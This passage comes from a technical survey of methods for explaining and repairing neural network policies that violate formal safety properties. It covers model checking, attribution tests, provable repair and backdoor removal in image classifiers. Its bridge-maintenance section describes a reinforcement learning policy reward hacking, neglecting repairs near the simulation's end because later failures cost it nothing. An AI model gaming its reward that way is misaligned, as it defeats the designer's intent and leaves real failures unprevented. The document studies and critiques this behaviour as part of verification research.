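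A direct test would be to compute the probability of failure separately for each of the three bridges. If neglect of bridge 3 is the problem, bridge 3 should account for most of the 3.55%. Storm could compute these probabilities on the same kind of chain, but Gross does not report them.

### Altering the policy and checking again

Gross next changed the policy in several ways and repeated a query after each change.

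| Change | Probability measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition of bridge 1 rounded to one of three levels | a bridge fails | 3.547% | 3.542% |
| Year input always set to the last budget cycle | a bridge fails | 3.55% | 7.54% |
| Major maintenance instead of replacement | a bridge fails | 3.55% | 3.55% |
| Major maintenance instead of minor | the budget runs out | 1 in 855,000 | 1 in 45,000 |

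The first change, feature lumping, gave the network a coarser reading of bridge 1's condition. The network received 2 for any condition from 0 to 3, 5 for 4 to 6, and 7 for 7 to 9, while the bridge itself deteriorated as before. The failure probability hardly changed, so the policy doesn't need the exact condition of bridge 1, even though it is most sensitive to that bridge. It may still need the approximate condition, because the three values still distinguish a sound bridge from a damaged one. Lumping bridges 2 and 3 in the same way would have been a useful comparison.

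Changing the year had the largest effect. Gross replaced each year with the matching year of the last budget cycle, 16 to 19, so the network always acted as if the simulation were about to end. This more than doubled the failure probability. Gross calls the behaviour reward hacking, earning reward in a way the designer did not intend. Maintaining a bridge reduces the policy's reward, but a bridge failure after year 20 does not.

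This exposes a bad habit, but it may not cause the 3.55% failure probability. A neglected bridge loses at most one level a year, so four years of neglect can only destroy a bridge that is already at level 4 or below. Gross also mentions that the other budget cycles gave the same result as the baseline. If this means that setting the year to an early cycle leaves the failure probability at 3.55%, removing the habit would prevent almost no failures. A query for failure within the first 16 years would show how many failures happen before the last cycle begins.

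The third and fourth changes are counterfactual action replacements, which substitute one action for another wherever the policy chooses it. Gross concludes from the third that replacing bridges is "entirely dispensable". That is true of this policy, because major maintenance would prevent failures just as well. But a policy that reached 0% might need replacements, so the result doesn't justify removing them from the options. For the fourth change, Gross reports only the effect on the budget. The effect on failures would have been more useful here because it would have shown whether the policy relies too much on minor maintenance.

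A change that lowers the failure probability is the best evidence of a cause. Only feature lumping lowered it, by 0.005 percentage points. The study therefore identifies several things the policy does badly, but not what causes most of the failures.

The simulator may also cause some failures. If the network chooses an action that the budget can't cover, the simulator substitutes the first available action in lexicographic order, which is to do nothing. The network's most common choice, made in 33.6% of states, is minor maintenance on bridges 1 and 2 and major maintenance on bridge 3. This costs 4 units, so the budget covers it only twice per cycle. Gross found no state in which the network chooses to do nothing on all three bridges, but these labels record the network's choices, not the simulator's substitutions. Without a count of substitutions, it is unclear how many failures they cause.

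### Removing inputs from a policy

VERINTER, an extension of COOL-MC, sets some of the network's weights to zero and checks the policy again. *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) explains policies mainly by cutting every connection from one input, which shows whether the policy's safety depends on that input.

They tried this in five simulated environments, removing one input in each. In four, the result changed by at most one percentage point. In the fifth, called Avoidance, the agent has to avoid collisions for 100 steps. Removing the agent's x-coordinate reduced the policy's probability of success from 0.68 to 0.25.

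The x-coordinate therefore helps the policy avoid collisions. This finding doesn't explain the 32% of runs in which the original policy collides. To explain those, an engineer would need to find a change that makes collisions less common. Removing an input also raises the problem of choosing a baseline again, because it has the same effect as setting the input to zero. For a coordinate, zero may be a real position, in which case the altered policy acts as if the agent were always there.

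Removing weights can also improve a policy. In a taxi environment, removing around 42% of the first layer's weights slightly raised the probability of completing two jobs. Gross and Spieker do not investigate which of the removed weights had lowered that probability, but a search for the cause of a violation would have to do so.

### Grouping neurons by when they are active

In *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2025) use the model checker to choose which states to study a network on. They collect the states that belong to a property, run the network on each, and measure how strongly each pair of neurons' activations correlate. The neurons and correlations form a graph. PageRank, an algorithm originally designed to rank web pages, then gives a high score to neurons that correlate strongly with other high-scoring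 neurons.

Their main experiments concern properties that the policy satisfies. A taxi completes one job with probability 1 and two jobs with probability 1. The first property involves 12 states and the second involves 206. For two jobs, the highest-ranked inputs were the passenger's destination and the number of jobs completed. Removing them cut the probability of completing two jobs from 1 to 0.25. For one job, the highest-ranked inputs were the fuel level, the x-coordinate of the destination and the number of jobs completed. Removing them cut the probability of completing one job from 1 to 0.

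Gross and Spieker suggest that without its top-ranked inputs, the policy picks one of the four destinations at random. Since the policy is deterministic, it more likely keeps driving to the same destination, which is correct a quarter of the time. Either way, removing these inputs confirms that they matter, but not that the ranking is accurate, because Gross and Spieker do not report removing low-ranked inputs for comparison. Correlations from only 12 states can also be high by chance.

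To explain a violation, an engineer could build one graph from states on failing runs and another from states on successful runs, then look for differences. The closest result so far comes from Gross and Spieker, who compared the states for two undesirable events in a cleaning robot: running out of energy (probability 0.6) and switching rooms wrongly (probability 0.02). The inputs ranked the same for both events, and 95% of the neurons' groupings overlapped. If the graphs barely differ between two kinds of failure, they may reveal little about either.

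### A weakness in a policy that meets its target

The policy in Gross's sepsis study does not violate its property. The model has 717 states and comes from about 17,000 patient records. The policy chooses among 25 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. The trained policy reaches a survival probability of 0.8751, the highest that any policy can reach.

Gross removed each input in turn and found that survival fell most when the removed input was the total fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. A second method, which shuffles the values of one input among the states and measures how often the policy changes its action, ranked the same input first in 93.4% of states. Gross suspects that the policy mostly continues or adjusts the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition, and that it might fail where past doses and condition are less closely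 linked.

This is plausible, but the network may instead use past doses because they are a convenient way to tell clinical states apart. Gross first trained it to copy an optimal policy, which only required it to distinguish the model's 716 fixed clinical states. Testing the policy on patients whose past doses don't match their condition would help to decide between the two explanations. Gross stresses that the benchmark should not guide medical practice.

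The study also introduces a technique that could help explain violations. COOL-MC can label each state with the input that matters most there, and PCTL queries can then refer to the labels. For example, Gross found that every run reaches a state in which the previous fluid dose matters most. For the bridges, an engineer could use the "until" operator in the query

P=?(bridge1_top U failed),

which gives the probability that a bridge fails and that the condition of bridge 1 was the most important input at every step before the failure. Comparing this with the total of 3.55% would show what share of the failures fit the suspected bias. The engineer would also need the share of successful runs that fit it, since a pattern that is just as common in successful runs would explain nothing.

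### Finding the decision that raised the risk

None of these studies identifies the decision at which a failing run went wrong. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) provides the calculations for this, but uses them to explain a shield rather than a network. A shield is a separate program that blocks an action if it is too likely to lead to a violation.

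They define the risk of a state s as the lowest probability, over all policies, of violating the property within the next h steps. The risk of an action a in that state is

risk(s, a, h) = Σ_s′ Tr(s, a, s′) · risk(s′, h − 1),

which assumes that the agent takes the safest available action at every later step. An action is unsafe if its risk exceeds a threshold chosen by the user. A state is safe if all its actions are safe, critical if only some are, and dangerous if none are. Once a violation has occurred, the state is unsafe.

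In the four-state sepsis model, with no limit on the number of steps, the risk at the start is 0.14 for a0 and 0.68 for a1. With a threshold of 0.2, the starting state is critical, and the shield allows only a0. With a threshold of 0.1, the same state is dangerous, and this shield would allow a0 only because it is less risky than a1.

Rieder and colleagues explain the shield with three trees. The top tree sorts states into the four risk categories using simple conditions, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The second, below it, gives the actions allowed in the current kind of state. When a user asks why the shield blocked an action, the third tree shows the most likely runs that start with that action and end in a violation, with just enough runs for their combined probability to pass the threshold.

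They demonstrate this on a frozen lake, where the agent has to cross a slippery grid without falling into a hole. At one position the shield blocks a move to the north, and the third tree shows runs that end in a hole with a combined probability of 0.08, above the threshold of 0.075. Every later move on these runs is the safest available one, so the agent can't make up for the move north by playing safely afterwards.

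The trees are much smaller than the shield. In the largest motorway example, the shield is a table with 232,216 entries, while the top tree has 57 nodes and the trees for allowed actions have 45 on average. A single tree for the whole shield would have 555 nodes. Rieder and colleagues measure how understandable an explanation is by its size, and leave a user study for future work. Some trees also depend on conditions supplied by the user, such as the distance to a hole, and might be larger without them.

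An engineer could use the same risks to explain a policy that runs without a shield. The decisions to look for are those where the network chose an action with a higher risk than necessary. Each one adds

risk(s, π(s)) − risk(s)

to the risk of the run, again with no limit on the number of steps. If the engineer multiplies this by the expected number of visits to s and adds up the results for all states, the total equals the policy's failure probability minus the lowest attainable one. In the four-state model, the choice of a1 at the start adds 0.68 − 0.14 = 0.54, which is the whole difference.

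For the bridges, the lowest attainable probability is 0%, so the added risks would account for the full 3.55%. Each state includes the year, so the engineer could group the results by year and by the condition of each bridge to see how much of the failure probability comes from decisions in the last budget cycle or from neglect of bridge 3. Gross checked the full MDP, which provides the necessary risks, but does not report such a breakdown. This method is not available for larger models, where checking the full MDP is impossible.

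The added risk identifies the harmful decision, but the engineer would still have to explain why the network chose that action in that state. This question concerns a single output, so attribution scores and sufficient sets can help answer it. The engineer would replace the violation margin with the score of the chosen action minus the score of the safest one.

### Strategies small enough to read

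Some properties concern an environment rather than a particular policy, for example that a machine's probability of failure is at most 1% whatever its controller does. A counterexample is then a strategy, a rule for choosing actions, that raises the probability above 1%. The strategy may assign actions to thousands of states, too many for a person to read.

*Counterexample Explanation by Learning Small Strategies in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2015) uses machine learning to represent such strategies in a shorter, more understandable form. The method covers properties about reaching certain states, with other objectives, such as long-run averages, left for future work. Rieder and colleagues cite it for the decision trees they use to represent policies.

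With a trained policy, the strategy is already known, but it is a neural network. An engineer could train a small decision tree to copy the network's choices in the states of the induced chain and then check the tree with Storm. If the tree breaks the same limit, it is a readable policy with a similar fault. In the four-state model, the tree's only rule would be to choose a1 at the start. However, the tree might fail for a different reason than the network, so the engineer should check that both make the same choices in the states that add the most risk.

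### Proofs about a single run

When the environment isn't random, or the goal is to explain a particular run, the engineer can extend sufficient sets from one decision to several. A sufficient set for a run specifies which inputs to hold fixed and at which moments.

Suppose the network in the running example acts twice, and the property is that its output must not exceed 1 at both steps. The input is A = (1, 1, 0.5) at the first step and B = (0.5, 1, 1) at the second, so the run violates the property. Explaining each step separately gives five of the six input values, x1 and x2 at the first step and all three at the second.

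Now suppose x1 can't fall by more than 0.5 between steps. If x1 is fixed at 1 in the first step, it must be at least 0.5 in the second. If x2 and x3 keep their values in the second step, the output is 1 + x1, which is at least 1.5. The explanation therefore doesn't need the second value of x1, and the other four values are enough to guarantee the violation. Explaining each step separately can't find this shorter set, because it leaves out the rule that connects the steps.

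In *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023) develop formal explanations for runs like this. A reactive system keeps responding to its environment, and their approach applies to any such system with a fixed number of steps, including recurrent networks. They believe they are the first to provide a formal basis for these explanations, and report that their methods are much faster than competing ones. They tested the methods on simple reinforcement learning policies and name larger systems as the main next step. They also suggest extending the explanations from inputs to hidden neurons.

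A proof of this kind covers one run. No single run accounts for the 3.55% for the bridges, so the engineer would have to explain many runs or choose the most probable ones, as Rieder and colleagues do for their third tree.

Formal explanations can also help the model checker find a real violation. *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent, Wu and colleagues) checks whether a policy can ever reach an unsafe state in an environment without probabilities. The method groups states that satisfy the same simple conditions, such as x ≤ 3, and searches for an unsafe path through the groups. Such a path may be spurious because the network chooses the required action in one state of a group but not in the state that the policy can reach. The checker then adds conditions to separate the two states.

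The original version added a condition for every variable that differed between the states. Vinzent and colleagues instead use an adapted form of VeriX to find the variables that matter to the network's choice. They start from the state with the required action, let variables move towards their values in the other state, and search for the smallest change at which some variables have to stay fixed. The checker then adds conditions only for these fixed variables.

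Vinzent and colleagues call the results inconclusive. In one task with six blocks, the new method reduced the conditions added for this reason from 30 to 17 on average, but raised the number of rounds from 20 to 31. Of the 16 problems that at least one version solved, versions that used VeriX were fastest on seven, versions that used all the differing variables were fastest on five, and choosing variables at random was fastest on one.

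Their explanations apply to spurious paths, which the checker discards. The same kind of query could explain a real unsafe path by finding which variables determine the network's action at each step. Their benchmarks would be of little use for testing this, since the checker proved only one of the 18 policies unsafe.

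## Checking an explanation and using it to repair the network

If x1 and x2 produce the violation at A, lowering one of them far enough should remove it, and if h1 is responsible, weakening h1 should too. An engineer can test both claims. An explanation that passes these tests can guide a repair, although some repair methods don't need an explanation.

### Changing the named inputs and neurons

The test that takes the least computation is to change the inputs listed in the explanation, within their allowed ranges, and run the network again. At A, lowering x1 to 0.5 reduces y to 1 and removes the violation. An explanation that listed x3 would fail this test, because y stays at 2 for every value of x3.

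An explanation can pass this test and still be incomplete. At B, changing any one of the three inputs can remove the violation, so an explanation that names only x2 passes. The engineer can check for missing inputs by holding x2 at 1 and changing the others. Lowering x3 to 0.5, for example, also brings y down to 1. As a control, the engineer can also change the same number of inputs chosen at random. If that removes the violation just as easily, the test hasn't shown that the inputs in the explanation matter more than the others.

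*Local Additive Feature Attribution (2026)* describes insertion curves for checking a long ranking of inputs. The tester starts from a baseline such as a blurred image, adds features in order of their scores, and plots the prediction, which should rise quickly if the scores are faithful. For a violation, the engineer would plot the margin. Moving from (0, 0, 0) to B in the order given by integrated gradients (x3, x2, x1) takes the margin from −1 to 0, 0 and 0.5. The order given by LRP (x2, x3, x1) takes it from −1 to −1, 0 and 0.5. The first curve rises sooner, which favours integrated gradients. However, both methods rank x1 last, and the property breaks only when x1 is added, so the engineer should also record where the margin turns positive.

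*XU-RS (2026)* repeats a common objection to replacement tests. The altered input may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output may reflect the strangeness of the replacement rather than the importance of the original value. This is less of a problem when the test checks a property, because the precondition defines which inputs count. If the replacement is an allowed value, the network has to satisfy the property there too, however strange the input looks. The test is not fair if the replacement, such as a black patch, falls outside the permitted range.

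After changing the named neurons, we have to verify the whole property again, because the change may fix only some violations. Removing h2, for example, fixes B but not A. If the verifier returns another counterexample, the explanation doesn't account for the whole violation. But even a proof that the property now holds doesn't show that the neuron was faulty, since a network that always outputs 0 would also satisfy the property. Removing h1 makes the property hold everywhere, but it also changes the output on 170 of the 410 sampled inputs that already satisfied it.

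### Trying the explanation on other counterexamples

An explanation of one counterexample may not apply to the next. The engineer can use a verifier to search directly for a counterexample that the explanation misses, instead of collecting more and repeating the tests on each. For A, the explanation is x1 + x2 > 1.5. If the engineer adds the opposite condition, x1 + x2 ≤ 1.5, to the precondition and runs the verifier again, it can return B, which shows that the network has another way to violate the property. The explanation of A is still correct, but a network repaired using only that explanation might still violate the property on B.

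If the verifier finds no such counterexample, every violation fits the description, but the description may still be too broad to be useful. In the running example, every violation has x2 above 0.5, but about 71% of the allowed inputs with x2 above 0.5 satisfy the property. The engineer therefore needs a second query to check whether any input that fits the description satisfies the property.

Another way to check an explanation is to measure the share of violations it covers. *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems (Marzari, 2026)*, a doctoral thesis, counts the inputs that violate a property and locates the regions that contain them, rather than finding only a single counterexample. Exact counting is hard, so Marzari also develops approximate methods with probabilistic guarantees. Counting violations with and without the explanation's condition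 would give the share it covers, which is six sevenths for x1 + x2 > 1.5.

### Small changes to the input

An explanation is hard to act on if it changes completely when the input barely moves. At (0.8, 0.9, 0.79) the output is 1.4 and the gradient is (2, 2, 0). Raising x3 to 0.81 changes the output only to 1.41, but h2 switches on and the gradient becomes (1, 2, 1). Both gradients are correct, because the slopes differ on the two sides of the switch. The engineer can recognise this case by comparing the activation patterns at the two inputs. If the patterns are the same, the instability comes from the attribution method, for example from random sampling.

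The sufficient set {x1, x2} is more stable here, because with x1 at 0.8 and x2 at 0.9, y is at least 1.4 whatever the value of x3. But stability alone doesn't show that an explanation is correct, since a method that always gave x3 the highest score would be perfectly stable and still be wrong at A.

Trying a few nearby inputs can miss the one that upsets the explanation, so some researchers apply verification to the explanation function itself, meaning the function e that takes an input and returns its scores. A typical property is

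‖e(z) − e(x)‖ ≤ δ for every z within ε of x.

If each input may differ from A by at most 0.2, then x1 is at least 0.8 and x3 is at most 0.7. This keeps h1 on and h2 off, so the gradient is (2, 2, 0) throughout the region. If changes of 0.3 are allowed, h2 turns on at (0.7, 1, 0.8). Because h2 may now be on or off, a verifier can let its slope range from 0 to 1 and pass that range back through the network. This gives a slope between 1 and 2 for x1 and between 0 and 1 for x3.

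*Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks (2022)* computes such bounds on how much an adversary could change the gradient. It produced certificates on six datasets and claims the first known formal certification of explanation robustness for general neural networks. Other certificates use randomised smoothing, which combines results from many noisy copies of the input. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning (2019)* guarantees, with a chosen probability, how many of the top-ranked features stay at the top, but the bounds for SmoothGrad with its recommended settings were too loose to guarantee anything. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing (2025)* extends certification to individual pixels and applies it to 12 attribution methods.

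Nham Le's 2024 thesis, *Verifying Explanations for Neural Networks*, connects verification and explanation in two ways. It treats the activation pattern as an explanation function and adds it to the usual robustness property, which lets existing verifiers cover a larger region of inputs. It also verifies explanation functions to compare explanation methods more robustly. Even with properties that suit the tools better, Le ran into scaling problems as the networks grew, so Le built a distributed SMT solver.

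Le did this work because a sensible-looking explanation is hard to judge. It may look sensible because the network reasons much as a person would, or because the method just reproduces the input without reflecting how the network works.

### Randomised weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) proposed a test for the second possibility. They replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the attribution maps before and after. A method whose maps hardly change cannot be explaining what the network has learned.

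In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. Gradients and GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values during the backward pass, failed, and so did its combination with GradCAM. They also showed that a simple edge detector, which uses no network, produces maps that look much like those of some attribution methods.

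After randomisation, the integrated gradients map still showed the shape of a bird, and the ranking by absolute score stayed similar. But the ranking by signed score lost almost all correlation with the original once the top layers were random.

The running example shows how both can happen. If the two output weights change from 2 and 1 to −1 and 3, the gradient at A changes from (2, 2, 0) to (−1, −1, 0). The signs flip, but x1 and x2 still tie for the largest absolute value, and x3 still scores zero. The gradient for x3 at A would be zero with any output weights, because h2 is off.

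*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) makes the same argument for networks in general. If the layers that keep their weights don't respond to a feature, the random layers above them can't respond to it either, so a faithful explanation should keep that feature's score at zero. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals around a layer, randomising one layer may leave the outputs largely unchanged. A faithful explanation should then change little, and the test would wrongly count the small change as a fault.

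The test can also reward a useless method. Its usual measure, the structural similarity index, contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps in a small patch, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a constant. If both maps are independent random noise, the expected covariance is zero and the similarity is close to its minimum. Noise therefore gets an excellent result. When Binder and colleagues instead blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the prediction, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than gradients and integrated gradients, which reverses their order in the randomisation test.

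Other studies found that the result depends on the task and the measure. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps (2021)* used images with several objects, so that networks trained on the same images could learn to label different objects, and guided backpropagation passed. *Hidden Monotonicity (2026)* randomised the last three layers of an image classifier. The maps from SplitLRP, a variant of LRP, kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals, but their structural similarity fell to around 0.5. In *qZACH-ViT (2026)*, one type of map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after full randomisation, but its top tenth of patches overlapped with the original by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

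*Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls these checks necessary but not sufficient. Given Binder and colleagues' results, even "necessary" is too strong if it means that every map must change by some fixed amount. An engineer can still use the test to catch a method that ignores the weights, by keeping the signs of the scores and using more than one measure to compare them. The test only needs to be run once per method. Sufficient sets don't need it, because the verifier's query already contains the trained weights.

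### Retraining on counterexamples

The simplest repair is to add the counterexample to the training data with a correct output, retrain, and verify again. In the running example, suppose retraining adjusts only the output weights, which start at 2 for h1 and 1 for h2. At B both neurons output 0.5, so both weights have the same gradient and fall by the same amount. When the weights reach 1.5 and 0.5, y is 1 at B and B satisfies the property.

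The verifier then returns A, where y is now 1.5. At A only h1 is on, so further training lowers only h1's weight, from 1.5 to 1. The weights are now 1 and 0.5, and the property holds for every allowed input. But training has also changed the output for correct inputs, such as (0.7, 0.7, 0.7), where it dropped from 0.8 to 0.4. Whether that matters depends on the network's task, which the property doesn't describe.

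Locating a weight first would have saved a round here, because Arachne's repair at B changes only the weight from h1, and the repaired network already satisfies the property everywhere. In a larger network, such a repair may not satisfy the property everywhere, so every repair needs to be verified again and tested for accuracy.

### Provable repair

A provable repair method chooses new weights that are guaranteed to remove specified violations. PRDNN, a 2021 method by Matthew Sotoudeh and Aditya Thakur, reduces this problem to linear programming, which finds the best values for variables under linear constraints.

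The running example shows why this is possible. The output is y = w1·h1 + w2·h2. Changing w1 and w2 doesn't affect h1 or h2, so at any fixed input y is linear in the two weights. Repairing B requires 0.5·w1 + 0.5·w2 ≤ 1. One solution is w1 = 2 and w2 = 0, which repairs B and leaves A at 2. The repair is guaranteed only for the inputs in the constraints.

Covering a whole region takes a few more constraints. Within one activation pattern, y is also linear in the inputs, so its largest value lies at a corner of the pattern's region. In the example, all these corners are among the eight corners of the allowed cube. At (1, 1, 1), y equals w1, and at (0, 1, 1) it equals w2. The other corners add no further constraints, so the property holds everywhere exactly when both weights are at most 1. The smallest repair is to lower w1 from 2 to 1, and the method finds it without using an explanation.

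Changing weights in an earlier layer is harder because it can switch later neurons on or off. PRDNN avoids this by keeping two copies of the weights. The original copy determines which neurons are on, and the edited copy computes the values. A successor, APRNN, keeps the ordinary architecture. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks (2026)* applies the approach to fairness properties.

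### Whether an explanation improves the repair

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, test SHARPEN, a repair tool that begins with attribution. To remove a backdoor, SHARPEN runs the same image, containing the backdoor's trigger, through the faulty network and a clean copy, and estimates each neuron's Shapley value in both. It selects the layers and then the neurons whose values differ most between the two networks. An evolutionary search then samples many changes to these neurons' weights, keeps the better ones, and shifts its sampling towards them. The search penalises the remaining defect, any loss of accuracy, abnormal activations and large weight changes.

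The researchers repeated the search on randomly chosen neurons and on the neurons with the lowest scores.

| Defect | Top-ranked neurons | Random neurons | Lowest-ranked neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | −99.1% | −0.5% | −0.05% |
| Adversarial images | −95.0% | −0.5% | −0.7% |
| Unequal treatment by race | −90.8% | −36.4% | −16.7% |

As in the CARE and Arachne experiments, choosing the right neurons made a large difference. Searching fewer weights also helps. In a backdoor test, results were best with 20 neurons and got worse with more. But the comparison with random neurons doesn't show that attribution works better than a method with no localisation step.

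Sun and colleagues ran APRNN, one such method, on the same image networks. Each cell below gives the change in the attack's success rate, then the change in ordinary accuracy.

| Network and attack | APRNN | SHARPEN |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, blended backdoor | −99.9%, −1.7% | −98.1%, −0.8% |
| Traffic signs, blended backdoor | −99.8%, −31.6% | −100.0%, +0.5% |
| Larger photographs, blended backdoor | −80.9%, +1.3% | −86.9%, −2.6% |
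| Small photographs, adversarial | −68.6%, −0.6% | −95.0%, −0.7% |
| Traffic signs, adversarial | −96.7%, −34.0% | −99.8%, −0.4% |

SHARPEN usually did better, mainly because APRNN sometimes lost a third of the network's accuracy. However, the tools differ in their objectives and search methods, so we can't tell from these results how much the explanation helped. A cleaner experiment would run APRNN on the layer that SHARPEN selects and on other layers. Sun and colleagues also give each tool a combined score, the change in accuracy minus the change in the attack's success rate. SAU, which removes backdoors by adversarial unlearning, beat SHARPEN on this score for two of the three backdoors tested with the larger photographs, but did much worse on the other networks.

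For fairness, SHARPEN reduced unequal treatment by 78% on average, compared with 68% for IDNN, which freezes the outputs of selected neurons. PRDNN, CARE and ADF, which retrains on generated discriminatory examples, averaged reductions between 15% and 44%.

Some of the figures should be treated with caution. The backdoor results list another tool, INNER, as raising accuracy on traffic signs by 19.86% from a starting point of 86.89%, which would put it above 100%. SHARPEN's headline advantage of 10.56% over INNER depends on this entry. In one test, SHARPEN itself reduced accuracy by 11.3%.

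The localisation step also assumes access to a clean copy of the backdoored network, which a verifier's user normally doesn't have. An engineer who had one could deploy it instead. For other violations, there may be no clean version to compare with, and the engineer would have to compare inputs that violate the property with inputs that the network handles correctly.

These percentages don't prove that any violation has disappeared. SHARPEN measured success on test images, and a 99.1% reduction from the initial rate of 97.25% means the trigger still works on roughly 0.9% of them. APRNN's guarantee covers only images within its constraints, so a provable method can leave part of the defect in these tests.

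A repair may also move the problem elsewhere, as when holding h1 at its average output made (0, 0, 1) a new violation. *DeepProv (2025)*, which guides repairs with graphs of how activations flow during inference, found that repairs for one attack often helped against others, but only partly, and less so for more complex attacks. On handwritten digits, repairs across three layers raised accuracy under one standard attack from 5.3% to 73.1%, while accuracy on ordinary images dropped from 97.7% to 97.1%. The location of the repair mattered here as well, since repairing only the first of these layers reached 63.7% under attack, compared with 10.8% and 9.0% for the other two.

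After a repair, the old explanation may no longer be true. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* shows how to bound how far the gradient changes when the weights change by a limited amount. Marzari constructs counterfactual explanations, which give a changed input that would lead to a different outcome, so that they remain valid after fine-tuning with a guaranteed probability. For larger repairs, it is safer to compute the explanation again.

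### Attribution inside a verifier

Demarchi and Guidotti (2022), in *Counter-Example Guided Abstract Refinement for Verification of Neural Networks*, combine LRP with verification much as Sbai does, but use it to refine the verifier's approximation. When the over-approximation yields a possible violation that the verifier can't confirm, LRP scores the neurons on a nearby input. The verifier combines these scores with the size of each neuron's approximation error and treats the most significant neurons exactly in the next attempt. In their experiments, this did not improve on their original algorithm.

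The running example suggests one reason. LRP assigns the whole output to h1 at (1, 1, 1), the spurious counterexample to y ≤ 2.25, although the proof needs to split only on h2.

### Whether engineers benefit

SHARPEN's search uses the attribution scores automatically, so its success doesn't show that the scores would help an engineer understand the failure. Sun and colleagues illustrated the scores' readability with example heatmaps but did not test it with users. Rieder and colleagues did not test their decision trees with users either.

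Ordinary model checking offers some indirect evidence that such explanations are useful. IBM put Beer and colleagues' red-dot explanations into its verification platform, so it evidently considered them useful enough to ship, but this doesn't show whether engineers found faults faster with the dots than without them.

Adebayo and colleagues found that attribution maps from a network trained on random labels still followed the shape of the digit, and thought an analyst could mistake them for legitimate explanations. This is a reason to measure whether explanations help engineers repair a network. A fair study would give every engineer a counterexample, with either no explanation, a tested explanation, or a plausible but wrong one. The engineers would predict which change restores the property and then attempt a repair, and a verifier would check the results.

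## What it costs, and how the pairing is made to scale

Explaining a violation takes three steps that require very different amounts of computation. Finding the counterexample takes one query to a checker, scoring it takes a few passes through the network, and proving which inputs produce the violation can take a separate query for every input.

Scoring is the step that takes the least compute. The gradient and LRP each need one forward and one backward pass. Integrated gradients repeats both passes at every point it samples between the baseline and the counterexample, usually a few dozen or a few hundred points. LIME and sampled Shapley values need hundreds or thousands of forward passes, but even these take only seconds on a small image network.

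Finding a counterexample is often quick because the checker can stop at the first one, while a proof has to cover every case. The same difference affects sufficient sets, since dropping an input requires a proof, but keeping one requires only one example that restores the property.

### Why one query can take so long

Deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a property is NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues showed when they introduced Reluplex. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but the time known algorithms take to find one grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the worst case.

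The running example shows where the difficulty comes from. If every input is either 0 or 1, then h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) equals 1 exactly when x1 and x2 are both 1, so it computes "x1 and x2". Likewise, h2 = ReLU(x3 − x1) computes "x3 and not x1". Layers of such neurons can evaluate any formula of propositional logic. A verifier that was always fast could therefore quickly decide whether any such formula can be true, which nobody knows how to do. (A full proof also has to deal with inputs between 0 and 1.)

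Finding a smallest sufficient set is harder still. It requires deciding whether fixing some set of k inputs makes the property fail for all values of the other inputs, which adds a search over sets to a problem that is already hard for each set. In 2020, Pablo Barceló and colleagues proved that the corresponding problem for explaining predictions is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP. Trying every set would be infeasible even with a verifier that answered instantly, since there are about 10^39 ways to choose 20 pixels from 784. Finding a minimal set takes only one query per input.

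### The arithmetic of one explanation

A handwritten digit has 784 pixels. With one 10-second query per pixel, finding one minimal set takes 7,840 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. Explaining 100 counterexamples this way would take nine days on one machine.

Ten seconds is only an illustration. VeriX's average of 175 seconds per digit is about 0.2 seconds per pixel, but larger networks can take far longer. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) stop each query after 60 or 300 seconds, depending on the benchmark. If all 784 queries ran to these limits, one explanation would take 13 or 65 hours. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* that the queries also become harder as the algorithm proceeds, because each dropped pixel gives the verifier another free input to consider.

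Testing pixels in batches, as VeriX+ does, reduces the number of queries only if many batches pass. If no pixel can be left out of the explanation, every batch fails, and the algorithm keeps splitting batches until it has tested each pixel alone. For n pixels, that takes 2n − 1 queries. A 784-pixel image of a digit would need 1,567, almost twice as many as testing the pixels one by one. Batches therefore help least with large explanations, such as those of misclassified images.

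### FANNet+: fewer states, and samples of the input range

FANNet, the early tool that infers causes from many counterexamples, scaled poorly even before the explanation step because its transition system listed every combination of noise separately. One test network predicts heart disease from 13 measurements, four of which receive noise. With noise of up to ±1% in whole percentages, there are 3^4 = 81 combinations. Pairing each with two possible diagnoses and adding a starting state gives 163 states. At ±10% there are 388,963 states, and one check took about 87,800 seconds, just over a day.

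*Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation* (Naseer, Hasan and Shafique, 2023) represents the noise by a symbol instead. States with the same diagnosis then merge, leaving three states however wide the noise range is. The limits on the noise move into the property, which becomes "either the diagnosis is always correct, or the noise eventually exceeds its limits". This property is harder to check, but the model is so much smaller that the check at ±10% noise took about 15 seconds. The paper's largest reported speedup is a factor of 8,000.

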